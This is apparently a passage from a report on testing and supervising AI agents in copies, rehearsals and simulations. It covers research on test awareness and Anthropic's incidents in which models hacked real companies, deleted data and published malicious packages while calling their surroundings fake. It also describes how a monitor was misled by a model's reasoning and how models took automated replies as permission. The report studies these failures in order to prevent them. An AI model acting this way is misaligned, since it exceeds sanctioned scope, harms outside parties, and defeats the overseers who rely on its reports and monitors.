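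To find out whether test awareness changes a model's behavior, researchers vary the awareness and keep the task the same. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes how to identify the internal activity associated with test awareness, strengthen or weaken it while the model works, and compare the results. Other researchers add or delete sentences about testing in the model's reasoning.

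Evidence is mixed on whether agents act differently when they recognize a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which removing reasoning about being tested could increase covert actions, while *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. An agent that scores high on recognizing copies therefore won't necessarily act differently in one.

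### Why most of the evidence comes from safety tests

Developers use safety tests to decide whether to release a model, so they need to know whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test. They also have plenty of records from both tests and real use. None of these studies compares a live mailbox with a copy of it, though that comparison would answer the freelancer's question more directly.

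A typical safety test differs from real use by giving the agent both an unusual task, such as one with an opportunity for sabotage, and invented surroundings. The freelancer's working copy differs only in its surroundings, because her request and letters are real. Recognition rates from safety tests therefore probably overstate how often an agent would recognise a working copy.

They may be a better guide to a rehearsal with invented clients and cloned services. Even a careful clone can differ from the original in small ways. *ClawsBench* (2026) documents 65 quirks its developers found while imitating Gmail, Slack and three other services.

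### Real tasks in a test environment

The UK AI Security Institute separated the effect of the task from the effect of the surroundings (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Its researchers started with logs of institute staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model summarised the task in each session, and the researchers gave that task to an agent in a simulated environment, where another model played the user and generated the tools' replies.

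The simulation used Petri, an open-source tool for testing models in simulations. The researchers found Petri's own simulations unrealistic, so they studied the requests that Claude Code sends and imitated its tools and system prompt. They also ran invented tasks in the same environment. In these tasks, the agent was a research assistant at an AI company and had a chance to sabotage safety research. This gave them three sets of sessions.

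| Sessions | Task | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Staff using Claude Code | Real | Real |
| Staff tasks run again | Real | Simulated |
| Sabotage tests | Invented | Simulated |

The first two sets contain the same tasks, so a model that can tell them apart must be responding to something other than the task. The researchers showed models one session from each set and asked which was more likely to be a test. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, but most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

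The sabotage tests were easier to recognise. Every model that made these comparisons judged them more test-like than the staff sessions, and the models often gave the high stakes and sensitive situations as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the improved environment less test-like than the original Petri in 74% of comparisons, but the effect was too small to make an unusual task seem real.

The tested models could hardly tell the repeated staff tasks from real sessions, even though another model made up every tool reply. This is encouraging for working copies such as the freelancer's, which would contain her actual letters and a working database.

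But this evidence is limited to coding and to comparisons by three Claude models. All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model produced its own simulated sessions, so the models may have been responding partly to differences in writing style. Results below 50% suggest this, because they mean a model picked the real session as the test more often than not.

Souly and colleagues add that suspicion caused by a task matters less if the same task also occurs in real use. A request to pay a large invoice to a new bank account might look like a test to the freelancer's agent even on her live account. If so, a rehearsal that makes the agent suspicious would still be a fair guide to how it will behave in real use.

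### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Reusing real conversations is another way to avoid invented tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI published a method for this, which it uses to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start with a ChatGPT conversation with an earlier model, after software has removed identifying details. They choose one of the user's messages at random, delete everything after it and have the new model write the next reply. The new model therefore sees a real request and the real conversation that led to it, but no user receives its reply.

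The researchers measured evaluation awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They had a separate run of the model classify each complete conversation as a test or real use. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a safety test. They also looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will check or grade the answer.

| Measure | Real use | Conventional tests | Simulated deployment |
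|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% | At most 14% |
| Mentioned a safety test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% | At most 0.05% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76% | At most 0.3% |

The last column follows from the finding that all three rates in the simulation were within 2.6 times those in real use. The second row includes only conventional safety tests, because the researchers found no such statements in tests of ability.

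The conditions of the comparison favoured the simulation. GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations and wrote only one reply in each. The data also left out sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and conversations with file attachments. An agent that spends two hours in a copied mailbox would have many more chances to notice something wrong.

Even a model with little awareness that it is in a simulation may behave differently in real use. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this 21-fold error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. The freelancer's rehearsal could mislead her in the same way even if the agent never suspected it was a rehearsal.

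A second experiment comes closer to a working copy. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own staff and had a language model simulate the replies from the agent's tools. The simulator could draw on the original session and a database of past tool replies, run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and use read-only access to network services.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the start of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without any of the extra material, the simulated ending fooled the judge 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the simulated ending fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, very close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each kind of material helped on its own. Much of the realism therefore came from copied data and access to real services. The freelancer could provide these with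 a snapshot of her mailbox and a read-only connection to her calendar.

The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, although they also improved the judge as they went. A stronger model might still find differences. The judge saw a real ending beside the simulated one, which makes differences easier to see than they would be for an agent. But it could only read a finished record, whereas an agent can examine its surroundings as it works.

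### Realism through extra computation

Safety testers can't rely only on past conversations, because they also need to know what a model would do in rare and dangerous situations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) describes two ways to make invented tests more realistic. As in the UK study, one model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the tool replies.

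In a method called critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next message or tool reply, and a second instance of the tested model criticises whatever makes the draft look like part of a test. The auditor rewrites the draft, and the tested model chooses the version that looks more like real use. In the main experiments, four drafts each went through two rounds of this process, and the resulting versions were then compared and eliminated until one remained.

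The researchers showed the tested model a test session beside a real one and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model picked the test session. A rate of 50% would mean the model couldn't tell test sessions from real ones.

| Tested model | Ordinary test | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
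| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The gains are real, but all four models could still usually tell which session was the test.

The other method, DISH, runs the tested model inside the software people normally use with it, such as Claude Code for Claude models, while the auditor still supplies the simulated events. In coding tests, DISH raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but the rate for the four other models reached only 2% or 3%.

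Ahlqvist and colleagues compared both methods with the earlier realism filter in Petri 2.0, which scores each of the auditor's actions against written instructions and requests a revision only if the score is too low. Critique refinement revises every action, relies on the tested model's own judgment of what looks real, and compares versions side by side. In the coding tests, the filter did not exceed 1% for GPT-5.5, while the two new methods together reached 9%. The combination also had the highest win rate for each of the five models.

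Critique refinement needs extra computation for every action, so the researchers checked whether longer tests with several attempts would make better use of a similar amount of computation. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic of those attempts had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same comparisons. Critique refinement also drew tests away from their purpose, because the easiest way to make a dangerous situation look realistic is to make it less dangerous. A rating of how well the tests of GPT-5.5 followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

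Ahlqvist and colleagues then tried the UK institute's approach on 50 real Claude Code sessions. They started each simulation from the user's first request and compared it with the original session. When either method was used on its own, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked out the real session more than 80% of the time, whereas the best model in the UK study managed 62%. The two studies used different sessions and simulations, so better models may not explain the whole difference. Still, *EvalDetectBench* also found that newer models recognise tests better, and the UK study's near-chance results probably don't hold for current models.

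The freelancer would gain little from critique refinement, since she doesn't need invented mail. It could help in a rehearsal where a language model plays her clients. Running the agent in its usual software is easier, and she would probably do that anyway.

### What an agent can conclude from a cue

A realistic copy gives the agent fewer cues, but what the agent should conclude from a cue also depends on how common copies are, just as the meaning of a honeytoken alarm depends on how common misbehaviour is. Suppose a certain cue appears in 90% of copies and 10% of live accounts. These numbers are only an illustration. If c is the share of the agent's work that takes place in copies, Bayes' rule gives

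P(copy, given the cue) = 0.9c / (0.9c + 0.1(1 − c))

If 5% of the work takes place in copies, the probability that an agent that sees the cue is in a copy is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, so the agent is still more likely to be in a live account. If 95% of the work takes place in copies, the probability is 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.005), or more than 99%. The cue multiplies the odds of a copy by nine in both cases, but those odds start at 1 to 19 in the first and 19 to 1 in the second.

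Making copies more realistic won't stop an agent from guessing correctly if it does almost all its work in them. Even if the freelancer removed every cue, an agent that did 95% of its work in copies could always assume it was in one and be right 95% of the time.

But an agent that recognises a copy can't conclude that its actions have no effect, since changes in a working copy can still reach the live account. The next table assumes the cue is equally common in working copies and rehearsal copies, and shows the chance that the freelancer will throw the agent's changes away when the cue is present.

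| Share of work done in copies | Chance of a copy | Changes thrown away, if 95% of copies are working copies | Changes thrown away, if 5% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 1.6% | 31% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 5% | 94% |

In the bottom row, the agent can be almost certain that it is in a copy. If most copies are working copies, there is still about a 95% chance that its changes will count, so it has little reason to be careless. If most copies are rehearsals, it is very likely that nothing it changes will last.

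This protection weakens if the agent can tell rehearsals from working copies. Suppose it knows it is in a copy, 5% of copies are rehearsals, and another cue appears in 90% of rehearsals and 10% of working copies. By the same arithmetic, seeing the cue raises the chance that it is in a rehearsal from 5% to 32%. The freelancer should make both kinds of copy with the same software and treat them alike. If she planted honeytokens only in rehearsals, an agent that found one could infer that its changes probably won't count.

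The calculation assumes the agent knows these proportions, but a real agent may start from a very different estimate. It can't see how often the freelancer uses copies, and much of its training may have taken place in replicas where changes weren't saved.

She could tell the agent that it is working in a copy and that she will apply the changes she approves. This is true of a working copy, so she doesn't need to disguise the copy. But the agent can't check what she says, and safety tests often present invented situations as real. The more often models encounter these tests, the less reason they have to believe her.

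## What agents do when they think nothing is real

An agent that doubts that its surroundings are real may behave better than usual because it suspects a test, and the freelancer's rehearsal will then make it look safer than it is. Or it may behave recklessly because it has concluded that nobody can get hurt. Recklessness does no harm in a rehearsal, but the agent could reach the same conclusion in her live account.

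The two errors can start from different suspicions. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, labels these suspicions separately. It calls an agent "simulation-aware" if the agent treats its environment as simulated but doesn't suspect an evaluation or treat the people and data as invented. Agents usually become simulation-aware after noticing that the clock advances with each tool call. This suspicion would be fairly harmless in a working copy, because the clients are real even though the clock may well be odd.

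### Behaving better under suspicion

Some evidence on the first error comes from simulated robots. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models eleven laboratory and household tasks, each with a harmless instruction but a hazardous scene. In one, someone asks the robot to clear a knife off a chopping board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Each task came in six settings, ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. The models chose the unsafe action in 14% of episodes in the chat setting and 47% with the simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models.

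Another model then searched the reasoning for signs that the robot's model suspected a test. All three open-weight models were unsafe less often in episodes with such signs. But suspicion was more common in some settings than others. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test in 61% of the episodes about an imagined robot, where it was almost always safe anyway, and in 29% of those with the simulated arm, where it was usually unsafe. The last two columns of the table show what the rates would be if suspicion had no effect within any setting, calculated from Alt's counts.

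| Model | Unsafe, test suspected | Unsafe, no suspicion | Expected from settings alone, test suspected | Expected from settings alone, no suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24% | 39% | 28% | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 38% | 29% | 37% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 63% | 56% | 63% |

The settings account for more than half of the gap for DeepSeek and Kimi, and all of it for Qwen. Suspicion may still have made DeepSeek and Kimi slightly safer. Alt warns that if the pattern holds generally, simulations will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in real use, but adds that awareness did not seem to influence outcomes systematically. The three closed models provide no evidence on this question, because two rarely returned any reasoning and the summaries from the third, Claude Fable 5.2, contained no sign of suspicion.

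A model that suspects it is being tested can guess wrong about what the test rewards. In one episode, DeepSeek was about to pour bleach into hydrochloric acid, which releases chlorine gas. It reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct answer, but then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured.

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) tested agents that looked after the crew of a simulated habitat, and it also found that awareness of the simulation gave no protection. Even before any attack began, Grok 4.7 called the setting a simulation about ten times as often as Grok 4.6 did for the same amount of reasoning, but its crew was no safer. After the researchers fixed flaws in the simulation, the agents stopped calling it a simulation in their reports but still did so in their reasoning. If the freelancer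 read only her agent's reports, she could miss its suspicion.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

The second error has already harmed real systems. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden information. In several of these exercises, built by an outside partner, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a set-up mistake had left them connected to the internet, and the instructions didn't limit where they could search.

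Anthropic disclosed three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026 after a review of 141,006 test runs. It disclosed a fourth that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs it attacked that company, and in at least one it downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.
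- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a credential leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target when the target machine shut down. It broke into an unrelated company's system, then recognised that the company was real and stopped.
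- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for ending the task did not work, and the model went on to break into another organisation's machine.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had received false information and, on this account, had acted reasonably on it. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two faults in the models, and the September assessment focused mainly on them. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to pursue a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed based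 only on what they said they believed.

The two accounts are compatible. The open network explains how the models could reach real systems, and the faults in the models help explain why they didn't stop once they had. Anthropic was assessing its own products in both accounts, and it has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### Why the models kept going

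To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without anything that had come before. The fresh copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement about the results of only about 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, which had spent some time testing whether the internet was real, the figures were 66% for fresh copies and 31% during the incident.

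This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, while the figures for the incident are based on remarks the model made unprompted. The original model had also read Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access, which was a good reason to doubt what it saw. But this doesn't explain why Mythos 5 never ran a systematic check. It noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it wasn't doing so.

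Replays of the incidents are stronger evidence. Researchers restarted each model partway through the incident, changed something in the record and observed what it did next.

| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Clues that the systems were real | Continued about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the machine was live on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
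| Research model | None | Stopped in 5.5% of replays |
| Research model | Reasoning that began by stating that the situation was real | Always stopped |
| Research model | Reasoning that began by stating that it was simulated | Never stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Accessed the real company's system in 69% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
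| Opus 4.7 | A message from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

The three models went wrong for different reasons. The research model behaved differently depending on whether it treated the target as real in its reasoning. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, so a notice about permission changed its behaviour, while more evidence that the company was real did not.

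Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. Adding clues just before it committed to publishing the package raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays with or without them. So calling the surroundings fake may have been partly an excuse to continue what it was already doing. Anthropic found weak support for this in the model's internal activity, but does not treat those results as decisive.

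The replays are also limited because they begin with a record of the model's earlier actions, and a model may continue a bad course simply because it is already in the record. The research model's 5.5% suggests that it stopped in the original incident partly by luck.

### Repeating the incidents in a simulation

Anthropic next built a simulated version of the hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

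In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. For Mythos 5, this was usually the whole environment, but in 24% of its harmful runs it treated the computers as real and the people as bots or actors. The freelancer's agent could make the same mistake on a live account if a client's replies were brief and formulaic.

These rates can't predict how often a model would harm real systems, because the models that called the environment fake were correct and the software running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour. Comparing Mythos 5 with the newer models is more informative because they all faced the same kind of scenario.

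The bias also affected one of Anthropic's safeguards, a monitoring model that reviews records after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But for the research model, the monitor relied on the reasoning, because the model mentioned the harm it had caused only there. If the freelancer has a second model review her agent's changes, it should review them once without the agent's explanation and once with it.

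### Keeping mistakes inside the stand-in

The most obvious lesson is to close the network. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to block every outside connection except the one to the model, to keep the key for that connection outside the environment, and to check both before every evaluation. A closed network would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the models concluded about their surroundings.

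Open internet access is risky even when agents aren't told anything false about it, as an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which the institute gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that their actions were real.

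Closing the network doesn't guarantee containment either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

The lesson also applies outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The known cases of this kind had minimal impact, but submitting a form is much closer to the freelancer's work than breaking into a system. Her copy may need a read-only connection to her calendar, and her software should block everything else.

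#### Names that match nothing real

Opus 4.7 gave two reasons for treating the real company as part of the exercise. It could reach the company's website from the exercise network, and the name matched. Nobody has tested how much the name mattered by itself, but avoiding the coincidence would have taken very little effort.

Checking that a name is unused isn't enough, because somebody could register it later. The model in the Mythos 5 incident could register the package name because it matched nothing in the public registry. An invented client's web address has the same weakness if somebody could buy it. Internet standards reserve a few endings, such as ".test" and ".invalid", that nobody can register. These are safe but make it obvious that the client is invented. The freelancer could instead buy a plausible web address and give her invented clients mailboxes there, so that any stray message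 comes back to her.

#### A stated scope and a way to stop

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated hacking exercise in which AISI gave the model the impression that it had internet access. AISI used ten scenarios in which the model had often attacked outsiders, even though the instructions listed which networks were in scope. When AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, these attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

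That is a large effect for one sentence, but four runs still crossed a clear line. Souly and colleagues think the model's awareness of the simulation may have caused some of its behaviour. It often reasoned about which parts of its environment were real, so the rates might differ on the actual internet.

The timing of the reminder also matters. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a message restricting the model to the systems named in its task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the message came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since the message. A rule given at the start of a two-hour job may have little influence by the end. The freelancer's software should repeat the rule before risky steps and block forbidden actions itself.

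Automatic replies can also undermine the scope. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and always received the same generic message telling it to use its best judgement and proceed. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was automated. If nobody is available to answer the freelancer's agent, the automatic reply should say that it does not have permission.

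The agent also needs an acceptable way to fail. Several of these incidents began when a task became impossible or seemed to be. Anthropic ran replays with the research model's instructions changed so that the model could end a broken task without penalty. The model ended the task in every replay that began where it lost its target, but in only 40% of those that began later, after it had started to consider whether the internet was real. The freelancer could tell her agent that "I couldn't finish this, and here is why" is a good result.

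### Telling the agent that it is in a copy

The freelancer can tell her agent that everything is real, tell it that it is in a copy, or leave it to guess.

Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tried the first option with models controlling simulated household robots. Early on, the models often called a baby in the scene a doll before acting on it, so the researchers added a sentence stating that the home and everything in the images were real. Even with that sentence, only two of twelve models refused in more than 70% of the hazardous episodes. The sentence was also false, and such false statements make it harder for the freelancer to convince an agent that it is in her live account.

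Telling an agent only that it is in a copy, or that nothing is real, is risky because the statement stays in the agent's context if the containment fails, as the Anthropic incidents showed. If a bug connected the freelancer's agent to her live mailbox, the agent could dismiss any sign that something was wrong as part of the copy.

Hiding the copy avoids a misleading statement, but an agent that recognises the copy anyway still has to guess whether its changes will count.

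For a working copy, it is probably best to tell the agent the full truth: it is in a copy, but the changes she approves will take effect in her live account, so it has reason to be careful. Nobody seems to have tested telling an agent this in a copied mailbox. It might even make the agent less careful, if the agent relied on her to catch its errors.

She can make it more robust by adding instructions. Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the agent has no access. If the network is open by mistake, the claim is false but the instruction still applies. She might write, "Treat every person and record here as real. If you reach anything outside this copy, stop and tell me." Both instructions would still apply if the copy turned out to be the live account.

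Rehearsals are harder, because it would be a lie to promise the agent that approved changes will take effect. If she makes that promise only in working copies, the agent will be able to recognize a rehearsal by its absence. She could instead use one instruction for both that makes no claim about what will happen, such as "Work as though every change will reach my live account". This would make rehearsals more informative, but her working copies would lose the explicit promise. If she seldom rehearses, the promise is probably more useful.

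### Whether training in stand-ins teaches carelessness

Developers train agents largely in simulated environments, for the same reasons the freelancer would use a copy. Anthropic suggests this may bias its models towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. A model could also learn that harmful shortcuts have no consequences.

In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the website or application was fake. In one case, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because the site was "a sandbox anyway". Most of these episodes came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that blocked the intended solution. The model was right that the websites were fake, but it was practising an excuse that would be harmful on real ones.

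Training does not seem to have reinforced the excuse. On the tasks where it was most common, its frequency in Mythos 5 fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late. Late in training, Opus 5 used the excuse more often than Mythos 5 (0.21%), yet it caused severe harm much less often in the simulated hacking exercise. So how often a model uses the excuse in training is a poor guide to how it will behave later.

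What the training rewards seems to matter more than whether it takes place in a simulation. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments where it could score well by cheating. This version carried out a simulated attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. The ordinary models had also trained in many simulations, which suggests that the rewarded cheating made the difference.

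Simulated training can also teach restraint. Anthropic has built versions of ordinary tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and it rewards the model only for accepting that the task can't be done. Researchers took a half-trained Mythos 5 and continued training one copy with more of these environments. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. The released model had trained without the early versions of these environments, partly because staff found it more usable that way, and Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

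None of these results isolates the effect of training an agent where its actions have no lasting consequences. Doing so would require training one agent on stand-in accounts and another on the same tasks in real ones, and few people would let a half-trained agent work in real accounts. The results do suggest how the freelancer should judge a rehearsal, especially if her agent keeps notes on what worked. If the agent empties a folder of client letters to finish tidying sooner, she should mark the rehearsal as a failure, even though she can restore the folder in a second.

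## When a copy is worth its cost

A working copy takes time to create, review and merge, and some errors get through anyway. Instead of using one, the freelancer could let the agent read her live account but not change it, limit which changes it can make, approve each action, or let it work freely and undo its mistakes afterward.

### Reading only, narrow permissions and undo

Read-only access prevents unwanted changes and takes almost no effort to set up. Supabase, a database hosting company, recommends it to customers who must connect an agent to real data. But the agent can still leak what it reads, and the freelancer has to make every change herself. Typing in the agent's corrections for 800 contacts, at ten seconds each, would take her more than two hours.

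Narrow permissions let the agent do part of the work. Google offers an MCP server for Gmail with tools for searching, reading, labelling and drafting messages, but none for sending them. Narrow permissions work well when the risky action is separate from the useful ones. They help less when the task is removing duplicate contacts, because permission to delete duplicates also lets the agent delete a real client's contact.

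Relying on undo doesn't restrict the agent, and it takes none of the freelancer's time unless something goes wrong. But other work continues before a mistake is noticed. Replit warns that restoring a production database to an earlier moment affects the whole database and can replace newer data. If the freelancer discovers on Friday that the agent deleted ten contacts on Monday, restoring everything would also erase her week's work. To keep that work, she would have to pick the ten contacts out of the backup.

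### Approving every action

Approval keeps the freelancer in charge only if she reads the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

The same article reports a more telling experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for an automated alternative, and the testers had none of their own files at stake. People may be more careful with their own work, but the drop during sessions suggests that repetition also makes them less careful.

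Many people avoid approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and attributes 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose because a session can otherwise produce hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

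Even an attentive reader may lack the information to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain that information. For example, the freelancer couldn't tell from reading a polite explanation for a delay that it drew on her doctor's letter.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval on tasks closer to hers. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of these seven and spent 142 seconds on the 18 prompts.

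Participants may have wanted some of the unrequested actions. Thirty of 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, they blocked 68% of the unrequested ones. Reducing the number of prompts didn't help. In another group, a model approved the routine actions and asked participants about only ten, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven. Fatigue may therefore matter less in a short session than in a long one.

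A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, but they blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. When the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

A model can also approve commands. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous ones. Willison agrees that this is better than constant approval requests but notes that it still lets 11% through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases of Claude overstepping. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. The freelancer could also run a check like this inside a copy.

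### Reviewing the finished work

A working copy replaces many small approvals with one review at the end. People seem to scrutinise larger proposals more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, though a plan also contains more to disagree with. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers combined later review with limits set in advance, joint planning and monitoring during the work.

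People who review an agent's work afterward often miss its mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

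In 65 of the 71 tasks, the agents did more than run the supplied checks, but only 35 tasks included a targeted check that produced evidence that could expose the defect. One program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the example in the instructions would never reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. The freelancer could similarly miss errors if she skimmed 800 reformatted phone numbers. It would be better for her software to confirm that the agent changed only spacing and prefixes, and to show her the exceptions.

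Careful review also takes time. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The researchers chose defects that were hard to see, and the share of defects participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so these rates don't apply directly to contacts or invoices.

Sometimes nobody reviews the work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of agents' pull requests on GitHub had no recorded review and that a person took part in reviewing only 16%. But in projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, the figures were 30% for agents' work and 31% for people's. So the lack of review isn't specific to agents, and a developer may also read a change without leaving a record. When people do review agents' code, it can take longer. *Human-AI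 Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found 11.8% more rounds of discussion than for code written by people.

### A cost model

Let p be the chance that a task contains a harmful error and L the average loss from one. Direct access to the live account then costs pL per task. With a working copy, the cost is

c + r + qs + mpL

Here c is the cost of creating the copy, r is the cost of reviewing the changes, q is the chance of a conflict, s is the cost of resolving one, and m is the share of errors that review misses.

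Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 500 goes wrong and costs the freelancer $2,000, so direct access costs an average of $4.00 a task. A copy costs $0.10 to create and $1.00 to review, each conflict costs $5, and review misses 20% of errors. The conflict rates calculated earlier are 6% for a fifteen-minute task and 39% for a two-hour task.

| Arrangement | Creation | Review | Conflicts | Remaining errors | Total per task |
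|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | None | None | None | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Copy, 6% of tasks conflict | $0.10 | $1.00 | $0.30 | $0.80 | $2.20 |
| Copy, 39% conflict | $0.10 | $1.00 | $1.95 | $0.80 | $3.85 |
| Copy, 6% conflict, review costs three times as much | $0.10 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $0.80 | $4.20 |
| Copy, 39% conflict, review costs three times as much | $0.10 | $3.00 | $1.95 | $0.80 | $5.85 |

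Using a copy saves $1.80 a task over direct access when conflicts are rare and almost nothing when they are common. If review costs three times as much, direct access is cheaper in both cases. Once copy-on-write makes copies cheap to create, most of the possible savings come from reducing the cost of review and conflicts.

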